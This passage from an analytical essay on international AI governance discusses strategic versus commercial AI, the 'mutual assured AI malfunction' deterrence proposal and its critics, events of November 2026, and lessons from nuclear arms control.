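Max draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the security politics of AI. The paper separates "low-AGI", commercial systems for the public, from "high-AGI", systems that states develop for military, intelligence and other strategic purposes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Commercial AI has an ordinary regime complex of overlapping laws, standards bodies and voluntary frameworks. Max argues that strategic AI has no regime complex, because the institutions in one at least share an issue, whereas NATO's military AI programmes and China's are opposed efforts with incompatible aims.

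The argument relies on a 2020 study by Tom Casier, which found that trade and energy links between the EU and Russia continued after their strategic relationship had broken down. Contract negotiators deal with each other's actual problems, while leaders in a confrontation think in abstract images of an enemy that good practical relations rarely change. Max expects the same for AI, with cooperation continuing on commercial standards and safety while competition over strategic systems goes unmanaged. If that is right, no reform of the forums described earlier would produce a treaty on military AI.

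This explains quite well why so many agreements exclude defence and national security. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence on technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart also supports some of the pessimism, but there are good objections.

The example of Russia has become less convincing since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to 19% in 2024, and the EU decided to stop importing Russian gas. Commercial cooperation survived a bad strategic relationship only until that relationship got much worse, so cooperation on AI standards may be less secure than Max expects.

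The division between the two kinds of AI is also doubtful. Max describes strategic systems as leaning towards closed, predictable designs, but in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose main products are general-purpose models. Max acknowledges that technology and staff move between the two spheres, and treats the boundary as something states fight over. Still, if schoolchildren and intelligence analysts use the same model, a rule about how developers train it applies to both spheres.

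The United States and the Soviet Union at first lacked shared norms, transparency and verification for nuclear weapons, and built them largely through their agreements. This is the most serious counterexample to Max's argument that a regime for strategic AI cannot form because all three are missing. The paper is also purely conceptual. Max proposes several predictions but leaves others to test them.

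### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A different proposal assumes that the rivals will not trust each other and relies on threats for stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system that gave it permanent dominance. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, and because each side knows this, neither should try.

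Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation more or less exists already. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack, building large data centres away from cities, and giving each side a clearer view of what the other is doing.

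The logic can be put as a condition like the one used earlier for deterrence. A state has reason to sabotage a project when

q × L > C

where q is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. If L is 100 and C is 30, sabotage makes sense when it has more than a 30% chance of working. A developer that spreads its training over many hidden sites might lower q to 20%, and the threat would lose its force.

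RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that both sides can see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, over a project that has not yet hurt anyone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argued that deterrence needs clearer red lines that states can monitor. Jason Ross Arnold similarly objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state may miss a rapid breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse.

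The March strikes are limited evidence for both sides. They showed that data centres are vulnerable, since fairly cheap drones disabled some in a country with good air defences. But many customers could move their work to other regions, and Iran was attacking commercial services rather than trying to stop a particular training run.

MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the rest of AI governance. It depends on knowing where rival data centres are and what they do, which is most of what a treaty's inspectors would need to know, but the threat of sabotage gives every owner a reason to hide them. A cyberattack on a data centre might also be the kind of act that the UN norm on critical infrastructure discourages. Governments could resolve this conflict by defining which projects lose protection, but they would then be negotiating a limit on AI development. The threat of sabotage would be a way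 to enforce that limit rather than a substitute for it.

### The test of November 2026

Several of these developments came together within twelve days:

| Date | Event | Relations with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Shared responsibility |
| 12 November | China rejects American claims about "Chinese spies" | Mutual accusation |
| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration | Exclusion |
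| 19 November | American rule on remote access to chips takes effect | Exclusion |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI | Limited agreement |
| 21 November | UN mandate on autonomous weapons | Negotiation |

The accusations on 12 November concerned a spy scandal at Nvidia. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing that day, Mao Ning accused the United States of using such stories as a pretext for technology restrictions, but said in the same answer that China was ready to work with it on what the two presidents had agreed. China rejected the American security claims but did not cancel the meeting over them or over the San Francisco Declaration, so diplomacy continued alongside the restrictions.

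This partly matches Max's prediction, but with the subjects reversed. The two governments found some common ground on weapons, which should be the hardest area for cooperation, but competed over ports, minerals and commercial computing. Max could reply that supply chains had already become a security matter, and that the understanding on military AI was too vague to count as real cooperation. Both replies have some force, and the leaders published no joint text on AI.

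They did agree on a joint text on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), issued the same day in Shenzhen, has four points, none of which mentions AI. In the last, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and their countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. This evidence covers only one month, but it suggests that supply-chain clubs do not prevent vague agreements between rivals. It is a much weaker guide to whether rivals could agree on something precise.

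### What nuclear arms control suggests

Nuclear weapons have been a matter of national survival since 1945, and attempts to control them have had mixed results. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear activities, with penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the existing weapons destroyed first. Under the American plan, it would have had to let in inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States kept a monopoly. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949.

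The stakes were at least as high in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and missile defences. But by then each could destroy the other, so neither could expect to win the arms race outright. Both also had satellites that could count missile silos, and they promised not to interfere with these or other national technical means of verification. They could therefore verify the limits without inspectors on the ground.

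But the 1972 limits applied to launchers, not to the warheads on them, which satellites could not count. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on the number of chips or on training compute could have a similar result if developers put their effort into better algorithms.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes AI look easier to govern than it is. Governments owned the weapons, so they did not have to persuade or compel hundreds of companies to comply. A missile had no commercial use, and giving one up did not slow the economy. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapons did, whereas governments still disagree about what advanced AI might do.

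### When each direction prevails

High stakes alone do not determine whether states reach an agreement. Security concerns tend to block agreement when one side thinks it can win. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, and its present lead in chips may encourage a similar hope of winning. A lead matters less if leaders come to believe that the winner could lose control of its own AI, because coming first would not make their country safe. It therefore matters a great deal whether leaders describe the danger as the technology or as the rival.

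The two sides are also more likely to agree when they can check one narrow thing without exposing much else. For example, governments could exchange lists of data centres that they promise not to attack. The lists would reveal little, because satellites can already find most large data centres. Limits on military software would be very hard to check without exposing much more, and treating them as urgent would not make them easier to verify.

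New power over companies helps only if governments use it for restraint. A licensing office could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also speed one up because a rival is getting close. If a state may exclude anything it calls national security, the agreement will cover less each time the perceived threat grows. Negotiators would therefore have to include government projects from the start, perhaps with more confidential inspections.

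A frightening incident can push leaders towards either restraint or retaliation, depending partly on whether they can tell an accident from an attack. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, even before they signed the test ban. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could serve the same purpose, provided that it is working before the first serious incident.
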